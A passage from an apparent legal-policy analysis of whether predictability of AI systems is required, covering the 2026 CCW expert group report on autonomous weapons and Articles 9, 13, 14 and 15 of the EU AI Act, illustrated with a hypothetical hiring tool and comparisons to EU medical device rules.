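On 4 September the chair suspended the formal meeting, stopped the clock and asked delegates to reconvene in another room that evening to finish the report. They adopted it by consensus. Agence France-Presse reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that 128 countries had agreed and that the text was not yet public. The website of the UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

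It remains unconfirmed whether the predictability clause survived and, if so, in what wording. Partial evidence comes from the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in which In den Bosch described the adopted text to the committee preparing the CCW's next review conference. He listed the requirement of control and human judgement as one element, and as another, life-cycle measures that rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not mention predictability or reliability by name.

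In a statement to the United Nations meeting on its last day, Türkiye referred to legal reviews as paragraph 37. They had been paragraph 38 the day before, so at least one earlier paragraph had been deleted or merged with another. If the predictability clause survived without further renumbering, it would now be paragraph 38(c).

The same doubt applies to the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The ban was in paragraph 32 of the 3 September draft, and the United States opposed it, arguing that it was a new prohibition and that existing ones already covered the issue. In its statement, Türkiye still listed a paragraph 32 among the provisions worded with "must", but did not describe its contents. Austria later told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important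 paragraphs.

### Predictability listed apart from control

Predictability began as one of the measures for human control, and by the July draft it had become a separate life-cycle duty. The July and early September drafts still prohibited using a weapon when its effects could not be anticipated and limited. The chair's summary suggests that the adopted report also separates control from the understanding of effects, whatever its exact wording.

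The separation makes some practical sense. An officer launching a weapon can limit where and how long it operates, but she can't make its software more predictable. Engineers and testers can do that years earlier, and a life-cycle duty applies to the state while they are still at work. But a government could treat poor predictability as a shortcoming in its testing programme and claim that its commanders were still in control. Paragraph 32 of the July draft guarded against this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon whose effects they could not anticipate.

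The clause was also weaker than the ban because paragraph 39 set out only what states "should" do. Switzerland pointed out that this wording allowed the clause to go beyond existing law. Changing the clause's position therefore mattered less than if it had been a binding rule, since the December list of control measures also used "should".

The EU AI Act also spreads related duties over several articles, but this doesn't show that either set of drafters copied the other. The two debates had some contact. UNODA's programme for 1 September lists a side event comparing the AI Act with South Korea's framework law on AI, to consider how states could put human judgement and control into practice. The Nottingham speaker also told the group that binding instruments already used terms such as reliability and traceability. The event and the speaker's remark both came after the chair had moved the clause,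 so neither can explain the move.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the CCW's member states, at their Seventh Review Conference, endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Governments wanted different things from that decision. Austria argued in September that another mandate just to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and called for negotiations on a protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

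The Review Conference was due to take up the question in November 2026. Because the group had recommended a decision by consensus, a single government could block a mandate to negotiate, and therefore any binding rule on predictability under the CCW.

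## Does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require a predictable system?

Unlike the Geneva drafts, Article 14 of the AI Act is adopted law, although its duties do not apply yet. It does not expressly require a system to be predictable. The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and "foreseeable" appears once, describing misuse by people rather than the system's behaviour. Whether Article 14 implies a requirement of predictability depends on what it takes to oversee a system "effectively", which the legislators did not define.

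### What each paragraph requires

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The duty concerns the product, so if a ranking tool gives a recruiter no way to question a score or change the order, her diligence doesn't make the tool compliant.

A commander must judge an attack before she activates an autonomous weapon, whereas the recruiter can review the tool's list before anyone receives a rejection. Oversight during use can therefore cope with more unpredictability, as long as a person reviews the output before it takes effect. If the employer has set the tool to send rejections automatically, the recruiter is in much the same position as the commander.

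Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". With the hiring tool, the obvious risk is discrimination, and a foreseeable misuse would be an employer treating the score as final and refusing everyone below 60. This requires someone to predict the customer's conduct rather than the system's. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from 17 governments on the Commission's proposal, records that France objected to the same phrase in the article on information for users because it found possible misuse too difficult to predict.

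Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system, a requirement absent from the 2021 proposal. Unpredictability is not one of the three factors, but an unpredictable system would normally pose a greater risk and so need closer oversight. The ICRC treats similar facts about a weapon's task and surroundings as reasons to restrict its use, whereas under Article 14(3) they are reasons to supervise an AI system more closely.

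The provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The feasibility condition applies only to the built-in measures. A provider that can't build a useful explanation into a language model must still find something the deployer can do, such as having recruiters read some applications before they see the scores. If neither kind of measure works, Article 14 makes no exception to its requirement that people be able to oversee the system.

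Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, partly to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Knowing a system's limitations is close to being able to foresee its failures. For example, a recruiter who knows that a tool misreads foreign school grades can expect it to misjudge some applicants. But the legislators also provided for unexpected performance, so they can't have thought that this understanding would be complete.

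Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is in tension with any demand for reliability. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people are especially likely to over-rely on a system that works well, because it is then rational for them to turn their attention elsewhere. A provider that makes its tool more accurate may therefore make the recruiter less alert to the mistakes that remain.

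Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. For a non-deterministic tool, this seems to require some knowledge of how much the output varies. Suppose that repeated runs scatter around each applicant's average score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the average for Anna is 3 points higher than for Ben. If the variations are independent, the chance that Ben outscores Anna on a single run is:

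Φ(−3 / (4√2)) ≈ 0.30

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the list shows Anna fifth and Ben sixth, and only five people get interviews, a recruiter who takes the order as a settled finding has misread it.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) similarly turns Article 14(4) into practical questions about hiring tools. One is whether overseers know the risks of relying on scores without verifying their robustness, or on explanations that may be inconsistent. Another is whether the tool offers several alternative outputs instead of a single prediction. The legislators did not mention repeatability in Article 14, so these questions add it by interpretation.

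Under points (d) and (e), overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Neither power requires them to predict what the system will do. The recruiter can move an applicant from 212th place to third even if the tool is erratic, but only if she has some reason to open that application.

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The deployer can follow this rule without predicting the system's errors, because people check every match. If each checker misses a false match one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred.

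The weak point of the double check is the independence of the two people doing it. Portugal warned in 2021 that the check would achieve little if they sat side by side looking at the same screen, and the adopted text adds the word "separately" to the proposal's wording. France and Spain had wanted one checker instead of two. The adopted article lets EU or national law drop the double check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

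### From "fully understand" to "properly understand"

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 demanded more of the overseer's knowledge than the adopted text does. These are the main changes to Article 14(4):

| Subject | Proposal, April 2021 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of understanding | "fully understand" | "properly understand" |
| What the overseer must understand | The system's capacities and limitations | Its "relevant" capacities and limitations |
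| Purpose of monitoring | So that people can detect and address signs of trouble "as soon as possible" | "Including in view of" detecting and addressing trouble |
| Aids to interpreting output | In particular the system's characteristics and the available tools and methods | The available tools and methods, as an example |
| General qualifier | "As appropriate to the circumstances" | "As appropriate and proportionate" |

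Several governments had doubted that anyone could meet the original standard of full understanding. In comments to the Council of the European Union, Spain wrote that fully understanding a system could be impossible, and suggested "adequately" instead. Denmark thought that providers would struggle to design measures that gave an overseer full understanding, because this would also depend on the overseer's competence. Finland asked what "full understanding" meant.

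"Fully understand" would have been a strong argument for an implied predictability rule. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so read literally, the phrase might have kept such models out of hiring, credit and the other high-risk uses. "Properly" suggests the understanding that a particular job requires. A recruiter has to know if a hiring tool misreads foreign grades, but she doesn't need to know which of its billions of parameters are responsible.

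Spain also wanted the overseer to understand the impacts that might arise "in each use case". That would have brought foreseeable effects into Article 14 and moved it closer to the ICRC's definition, but the adopted article has no such phrase.

Portugal proposed a separate article on field testing that would have encouraged users to run a system on their own past data and check whether it performed as the provider had stated. An employer that did this would have learned how the tool ranked nurses, for example, even if the provider had tested it only on software engineers. Article 14 has no such provision for deployers.

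The final wording does not seem to have been a major political issue. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Council presidency listed 14 main elements of the compromise with the European Parliament, including biometrics, general-purpose models and fines, but not the general duty of human oversight.

### What "effective" means to legal scholars

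Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the purpose of oversight. If the aim is to reduce risk, an overseer is effective when she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which a badly exhausted person may be unable to do.
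- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

Predictability is relevant to an overseer's epistemic access. She needs to understand what the system is doing, what risks it poses and what will happen if she intervenes. She may be ignorant of some aspects, provided that she knows enough to achieve her aim. On this account, predictability helps an overseer but isn't a condition in its own right.

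Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, a claim close to the weapons campaigners' argument about accountability.

Article 14(4) meets these conditions fairly well. The powers to override and stop the system give the overseer causal power, and the points on understanding and interpretation give epistemic access. But Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection, in which a specific stop button stands beside a vague duty to create understanding. They also note that it does not mention the system's input. This matters in the earlier example of a tool that scrambles two-column CVs. A recruiter who sees only the output sees an ordinary low score, and would have to look at the text the tool extracted to discover what went wrong.

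Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and consider an overseer effective when she is effective enough for her context. They leave open how much is enough, and the same question is unsettled for "sufficiently predictable" weapons.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) focuses more on how the Act divides the work. The provider identifies the oversight measures but may know little about where its customers will use the system. The deployer knows the setting but mostly carries out measures the provider chose. The Act doesn't oblige them to cooperate before the system goes into use, which makes it difficult for either to foresee its effects. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants may not know that an employer rejects everyone outside the top five, and the employer may not know that the software is least stable in the middle of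 the ranking.

Drawing on the legal scholar Lena Enqvist's 2023 study of oversight in the Act, Corrêa and colleagues add that effective oversight is possible only if the system has good transparency features. They also warn that explanations can backfire, because people often take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining the explanation's content.

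The same article traces legal debate about human oversight back to autonomous weapons and says it later expanded to high-risk civilian systems. That claim about scholarly and political debate doesn't show that anyone drafting Article 14 took its wording or reasoning from the weapons talks, and the 2021 government comments on Article 14 don't mention those talks.

### Three ways to read the article

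One argument is that Article 14(1) implicitly requires predictability, because nobody can oversee a system "effectively" if nobody can anticipate how it will fail. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), written about the proposed Act, lends this some support by describing effective oversight under the article's first two paragraphs as "a rather strong and non-negotiable position". The duty to enable people to understand a system's limitations also supports the argument, since an overseer can't understand limitations that nobody has found.

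But a person can sometimes oversee an unpredictable system well by checking its work. Tool A has a 4% chance of misjudging any application, while tool B fails on every two-column CV and nowhere else. Among 400 applications, each would make about 16 mistakes if two-column CVs are as common as in the earlier test. A recruiter who knows about tool B's weakness and takes three minutes to read an application can correct all its mistakes in 48 minutes. To do the same with tool A, she has to read all 400, which takes 20 hours. If she reads only 40 at random, she will find one or two mistakes on average.

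The recruiter can therefore oversee Tool A, but doing so takes 20 hours, which removes most of the reason for buying it. If she doesn't have that time, or the rejections go out immediately, she can't oversee it effectively. This suggests a narrower rule than the one the argument started with. Article 14 seems to require that overseers can either anticipate where a system fails or have the time and means to check its output before it does harm. Even this rule is open to dispute, because Article 14(2) allows oversight to "minimise" risks without eliminating them.

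Article 14(4)(a) mentions "unexpected performance" as something overseers should be able to detect. The phrase would have little point if the law allowed only systems that never behave unexpectedly. The powers to override and stop a system also make most sense when something has already gone wrong.

Two recent papers fit this view. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override, not that one be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must take part in every decision from one who supervises a running process and can step in, and it places the Article 14 overseer in the second group. It adds that such supervision may protect people better than a clerk who must approve every decision but does so with little scrutiny.

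An overseer can recognise something as unexpected only if she expected something else. If a recruitment tool scores the same application 71 and then 78, the recruiter can't tell whether it has malfunctioned unless she knows how much its scores normally vary. Noticing unexpected behaviour therefore requires the system's ordinary behaviour, at least, to be somewhat predictable.

Many errors don't look surprising either. A ranking that puts women slightly lower than equally qualified men still looks plausible, and nobody will notice the pattern in one list of 400 unless they test for it. A supervisor who isn't involved in every decision will also miss mistakes in those she doesn't examine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) acknowledges that overseers can fail to detect inaccurate outputs, and that in some situations oversight may not be humanly possible.

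Article 14(2) directs oversight at risks "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". On one reading, predictability mainly falls under the articles on risk management, information for users and accuracy, and the overseer deals with the risks that remain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* reads the article this way, as a means of reducing risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate.

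This explains why Article 14 has no accuracy standard of its own. But "in particular" doesn't mean "only", so oversight also covers risks that the other requirements should have dealt with. Article 14(1) is also a separate duty, so a provider can't skip it by showing that its system is accurate. Nothing in Article 14 allows a provider to substitute a watchful recruiter for accuracy.

Human oversight also inherits some of the failures of the safeguards that come before it. If the provider's tests missed the problem with two-column CVs, its instructions won't cover it, and the recruiter will start out unaware of it too. She can catch what the engineers missed only if she sees something they didn't, such as the original CV beside the score.

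The ICRC is stricter about predictability than the AI Act. In its view, an attentive operator can't make up for a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee. If oversight under the Act is a backstop, much of the overseer's job is to make up for the uncertainty that remains.

The wording of Article 14 supports the backstop view and the duty to catch surprises better than it supports a general requirement of predictability. The change from "fully" to "properly" further weakens the case for such a requirement. Still, both views rely on the overseer knowing the system's normal behaviour and its relevant weaknesses. If she lacked that knowledge, a provider would find it hard to show that she can "properly understand" the system.

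### What courts and authorities have said

Article 14 takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, so no authority can yet penalise a provider for breaching it. Once it applies, technical standards may create a presumption that a system complies, but Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will still have to decide in a dispute whether oversight was effective. They consider defining "effective" one of the courts' main tasks in the coming years.

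The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled on human review under other laws. Corrêa and colleagues discuss a case on airline passenger records (C-817/19), in which the Court required states to give clear and precise rules to the officials who review automated matches. On their account, the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), about a German credit-scoring company, established that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. Data protection authorities had earlier said that meaningful oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

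The Court also touched on predictability in the passenger records judgment, holding that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria excluded self-learning systems that can change their assessment process without human intervention or review. This resembles the ICRC's objection to weapons that keep learning, but the holding relies on the word "pre-determined", which does not appear in Article 14, so a court could not simply apply the same reasoning there.

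In the meantime, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts are likely to settle whether a human can actually serve as the fallback in a high-risk system. For example, an employer buying a ranking tool in early 2027 could require the software firm to disclose every known failure pattern and report how much scores vary between runs.

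## Which parts of predictability do Articles 9, 13 and 15 cover?

Article 14(2) directs overseers particularly to the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, take those requirements to be Articles 9 to 13 and Article 15. Articles 9 (risk management), 13 (information for the deployer) and 15 (accuracy and robustness) contain most of what these requirements cover on predictability.

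The provider carries nearly all of these duties. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace this to Article 16(a), which makes providers responsible for a high-risk system's compliance. In the hiring example, the software firm must test the tool and write the instructions. Article 26(1) requires the employer to take measures to ensure that its staff follow them.

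### Article 9: foreseeable risks and tests

Article 9, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires a risk management system that runs for the product's whole lifecycle. The provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
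3. evaluate other risks that come to light in the data it collects after release;
4. adopt measures against the risks it identified in step 1.

For the hiring tool, step 1 should identify the risk that the tool marks women down, and step 2 the risk that an employer rejects every applicant who scores below 60. Step 3 might show, months after release, that nurses with foreign diplomas score poorly.

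The ICRC focuses on what the officer who launches a weapon knows. Article 9 instead depends on what the provider could reasonably have foreseen, so the knowledge may stay with engineers who never meet the recruiter. Step 3 of Article 9 also provides for risks that the provider discovers only once customers are using the system. This is easier to accept for a tool that ranks job applicants than for a weapon, because an employer can reopen a rejected application but a strike cannot be undone.

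Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes erratic behaviour that nobody can design away or usefully warn about. By contrast, the ICRC treats irreducible uncertainty in weapons as a reason for a ban. The limit in Article 9(3) may not matter much in practice, since a provider can nearly always write a warning.

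A provider probably has to act on misuse and on what it learns after release, even though step 4 mentions only the risks from step 1. This is only an apparent gap, because Article 9(5) refers to reducing the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps.

Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement, but at first it can only be the provider, which runs the process. There is also no scale of acceptability. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate mitigation, and argues that the duties should depend on how uncertain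 a risk is as well as how severe. If courts took that view, an unpredictable system would need stronger safeguards than a predictable one with the same average error rate.

The testing rules come closest to requiring predictability. Providers must test a high-risk system before release, and the tests must ensure that it performs "consistently" for its intended purpose. Providers must also set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to that purpose in advance.

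A probabilistic threshold is presumably a pass mark expressed as a rate or a probability. Suppose the software firm decides that its tool may disagree with experienced recruiters on at most 5% of applications. Its 4% on the 1,000 old applications passes. But a sample leaves some doubt about the true rate, and a stricter firm might want 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The upper limit is then roughly:

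0.04 + 1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1000) ≈ 0.0502

The same tool now narrowly fails. Either pass mark seems to fit the wording of Article 9.

Like the ICRC, the legislators set no numerical pass mark, but the provider has to choose one before the test, so it can't decide what counts as good after seeing the results. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page, in its wording before the 2026 amendments, says a provider's technical documentation must include test logs and dated, signed test reports. These would help an authority check that the provider set the pass mark first.

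A provider could set a threshold for repeatability too. With the scatter assumed for Anna and Ben, a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs on one application will differ by more than 5 points about 38% of the time:

2 × (1 − Φ(5 / (4√2))) ≈ 0.38

A firm that tolerated such differences in at most 5% of cases would have to change the tool. Averaging five runs for every score would be enough, since it reduces the share to 4.8%. But Article 9 doesn't require the firm to choose this metric, unless the word "consistently" implies that it must.

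### Article 13: what the employer must find in the instructions

Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the minimum contents, which include:

- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and "which can be expected", with the accuracy metrics;
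- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels;
- any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use or foreseeable misuse;
- when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people;
- where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment;
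- the human oversight measures.

The phrase "which can be expected" makes the accuracy figure a forecast. If a firm tested its tool only on applications for software jobs and then sold it to a hospital hiring nurses, printing the 4% without comment would probably breach Article 13. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page supports this reading, as it contains the recital under which providers should avoid misleading statements about expected performance.

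The duty to list circumstances that affect accuracy is the part of the Act that comes closest to covering foreseeable failure. A warning that the tool misreads two-column CVs falls under this duty. The Act refers to "known *and* foreseeable" circumstances that affect accuracy, but to "known *or* foreseeable" circumstances that lead to risks. If "and" means that a circumstance must be both, the firm could leave out a weakness that it should have foreseen but never looked for. The legislators more likely meant to include known circumstances as well as foreseeable ones, because otherwise a firm would gain by testing less.

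The list doesn't expressly include how much the output varies from run to run. A deployer could still argue that the duty to supply information for interpreting the output covers this variation, because close scores like Anna's and Ben's are hard to interpret without knowing it. But that duty applies only "where applicable", and a provider might reply that a score out of 100 needs no further explanation.

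Article 13 also covers part of what the ICRC means by knowing the effects. If the firm can foresee that customers will automatically reject everyone outside the top five, and that this may lead to discrimination, it must disclose this in the instructions. It need not describe effects that pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and "consistently"

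Articles 9 and 13 mostly concern what the provider finds out and passes on, while Article 15 sets requirements for the system's performance. Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The paragraph has the same wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, in a copy from after the 2026 amendments. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

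"In those respects" refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On the plain reading, then, a system has to keep up its level of accuracy, and nothing in the sentence requires it to give the same answer twice. The difference can be large. Suppose the firm runs tool A, with its random 4% error rate, twice on the same 1,000 applications. The tool will make about 40 mistakes each time, so its accuracy is steady at about 96%. But the number of applicants whose verdict changes between the runs is about:

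2 × 0.04 × 0.96 × 1000 ≈ 77

The employer's figures would look perfectly consistent, while 77 people owed their result to which run happened to count.

Article 15(4) adds that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Resilience differs from prediction because a resilient system can cope with problems nobody foresaw. Recital 75, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "unexpected situations" among its examples and suggests fail-safe plans that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies. A hiring tool might stop when it can't read a CV's layout and pass the CV to the recruiter, who would see the failure in time without having predicted it. This only works for failures the tool can detect, so it wouldn't catch a scrambled CV that received a plausible low score.

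A lawyer could also argue for repeatability from the word "inconsistencies" in Article 15(4). If the same application scores 71 and then 78, that is arguably an inconsistency within the system, and the provider must make the tool as resilient to it as possible. But Article 15(4) treats inconsistencies as disturbances that a system must withstand, whereas this variation is part of how the tool normally works.

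Providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, which the Act calls *feedback loops*. For example, the ranking tool might learn from the applicants whom the employer hires. If recruiters interview only its top five, the tool gets no data showing that the applicant in 40th place would have been excellent, and it keeps repeating its early mistakes. Nolte and colleagues point out that feedback loops can also affect a system that has stopped learning, if its outputs change the world around it, and that Article 15(1) may still oblige the provider to address them.

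The Act's conditions for learning systems address bias more than unpredictable behaviour. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any changes that the provider planned in advance, but this does not help a recruiter whose tool has changed in ways that nobody planned.

### How vague is Article 15?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They argue that "robust" has little meaning until someone specifies robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. A hiring firm would first have to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable, such as the share of suitable applicants that the tool finds, and then which disturbances matter, such as spelling mistakes, scanned documents or CVs translated from Polish.

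Their general definition is that a system is robust if its performance under some small disturbance stays close to its undisturbed performance. Robustness in this sense doesn't include repeatability, because there is no disturbance when the recruiter submits an unchanged application twice. A tool that gives the same application scattered scores could still do equally well on clean and misspelled CVs, and so count as robust.

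The choice of metric can also hide a problem. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(3) as leaving that choice to the provider, and they note that the same model may appear more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. A made-up test shows how. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are suitable. The provider tests the tool on ordinary CVs and then on scanned ones:

| | Ordinary CVs | Scanned CVs |
|---|---|---|
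| Suitable applicants wrongly rejected | 10 | 40 |
| Unsuitable applicants wrongly accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| Share of suitable applicants found | 90% | 60% |

The tool now rejects four times as many suitable people, but its overall accuracy drops by only two points, so a provider that declares only overall accuracy can call the tool robust. Annex IV offers some protection, because the provider must explain in its documentation why its metrics are appropriate for the system.

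Nolte and colleagues find the word "consistently" just as unclear, since the Act neither defines it nor specifies a measure. They suggest using machine-learning researchers' usual measure, the variance of a metric over time, where low variance could count as consistent. Suppose two tools both average 96% accuracy over four months, one with monthly results of 96, 95, 97 and 96 and the other with 99, 91, 98 and 96. Their variances are 0.5 and 9.5, which correctly identifies the second tool as more erratic. But this measure only captures changes in overall accuracy, so the tool that changed 77 verdicts between runs would easily count as consistent.

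They add that some variation is unavoidable, for example because training starts from random values or because test data are a sample, and that how much is tolerable depends on the context. This is a fair point against demanding perfect consistency, but it applies less well to the scatter between 71 and 78, which arises when the finished tool is in use and can be reduced if the provider averages several runs.

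Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which leaves the required level unclear. Nolte and colleagues resolve this by treating the first as a general principle that the second makes specific. On their reading, the provider may still take account of the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements, and may leave an acceptable residual risk.

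They also argue that providers must assess each component of a system and then combine the results. This would help with the tool that scrambles two-column CVs. Its language model may work very well while the program that extracts the text is faulty, and testing the model alone would miss that fault.

Nolte and colleagues found no explicit robustness requirement in the Act for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models on which firms build hiring tools. Suppliers of the most powerful models must meet cybersecurity duties, but they need not protect the models against unintentional causes of poor performance. The software firm is therefore responsible for the robustness of a model whose supplier has no matching duty.

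The Act's general wording is defensible because the Act covers exam scoring, surgery and border control, and no single accuracy figure would suit them all. Tamponi and colleagues accept that vague general rules fit a law of this kind, provided detailed standards follow. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a robustness guide that it describes as not legally binding.

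The vagueness weakens the rule on consistency more than the rule on accuracy. An employer can compare two vendors' declared error rates even without an official limit, and can ask why one vendor chose an unusual metric. But Article 15 doesn't require vendors to declare how much their results vary, so the employer may have no figures for comparing consistency.

### The four senses against the three articles

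The following table rates how far each article requires each of the four senses of predictability.

| | Article 9 | Article 13 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Partly required, if "consistently" covers outputs | Partly required, if deployers need it to interpret scores | Partly required, if "consistently" or "inconsistencies" covers outputs |
| Known error rate | Required: tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Required: expected accuracy and its metrics | Required: declared accuracy |
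| Foreseeable failure | Partly required: failures that create foreseeable risks | Partly required: circumstances that affect accuracy | Absent |
| Foreseeable effects | Partly required: risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Partly required: circumstances that may lead to those risks | Partly required: feedback loops in systems that keep learning |

The repeatability row is the most debatable, because every entry in it depends on a generous reading. Article 9(6) gives the best support for a repeatability requirement because, unlike Article 15(1), it doesn't tie "consistently" to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the purpose of a ranking tool is to put applicants in a defensible order. It is hard to claim that a tool does this consistently if it ranks the same applicant 5th on one run and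 60th on the next, but easy if she only moves between 5th and 6th for ten interview places. The law would then forbid variation that changes decisions and allow the rest, which seems sensible, though no court has adopted this reading.

Even the strongest row has a weakness, because Article 13 requires a breakdown of performance by groups of people only "when appropriate", and neither Article 13 nor Article 15 expressly requires one by type of document or job. Tools A and B can therefore declare the same 4%. Telling them apart depends on whether the provider has noticed tool B's pattern, and the Act relies on the provider's duty to look for foreseeable risks to uncover it.

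Practical guidance sometimes goes further than the law. In its compliance checklist *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS tells organisations to record robustness tests "for safety and predictability", but Article 15 of the Act doesn't contain the word "predictability". The checklist also applies the article to deployers, whereas Nolte and colleagues read it as binding the provider. Following the checklist would do no harm, but a firm couldn't cite it as evidence of what the Act requires.

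### Medical devices: a law that does name repeatability

Articles 9, 13 and 15 do not mention repeatability, but another EU product law does. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". It also requires diagnostic and measuring devices to be sufficiently accurate, precise and stable, and manufacturers to indicate the limits of accuracy.

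The parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood, is more exact. Its *General Safety and Performance Requirements* name "precision (repeatability and reproducibility)" as a performance characteristic, next to *trueness*, meaning the absence of bias. Accuracy results from the two together. The standard formula is:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

For a hiring tool, the AI Act requires only a combined accuracy figure, which doesn't separate consistent error from random scatter, though the two need different corrections. For example, two blood-glucose meters could each have a typical error of 0.5 units. If one always reads 0.5 too high, a doctor can correct it by subtracting 0.5, but repeating the test won't help. If the other is right on average but its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging four readings cuts the scatter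 to 0.25, while subtracting a fixed amount makes the results worse.

Medical vocabulary doesn't suit every AI system, since a job applicant has no true score in the way a blood sample has a true glucose level. But precision can be measured without a true value, because anyone can submit one application ten times and measure the spread of the scores. *Analysis on AI in Medical Device Legislation* (2021), by COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT, observed that manufacturers can describe software that analyses data in the same terms as a device that analyses samples.

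The medical rules on learning are also stricter than the AI Act's conditions on feedback loops, though less strict than the ICRC's near-total rejection of weapons that learn during use. According to COCIR, a device may change itself in use only within boundaries covered by its conformity assessment. If it learns from new groups of patients that the manufacturer never validated it on, it needs a new assessment.

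The medical phrase is weak evidence that legislators deliberately left repeatability out of the AI Act, unless there is also evidence that someone considered the word and rejected it. The phrase is also less strict than it looks, because "in line with their intended use" lets a manufacturer argue that harmless variation is acceptable. That would bring it close to the broad reading of "consistently" in Article 9(6).

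NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a summary by a certification body, confirms that high-risk AI in medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) page announced official guidance on how the two fit together. A patient whose scan goes through such software is therefore protected by an explicit rule on repeatability, unlike the job applicant. The overlap may change, since the Commission proposed in December 2025 to amend the medical rules and the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I.

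### Where these duties meet human oversight again

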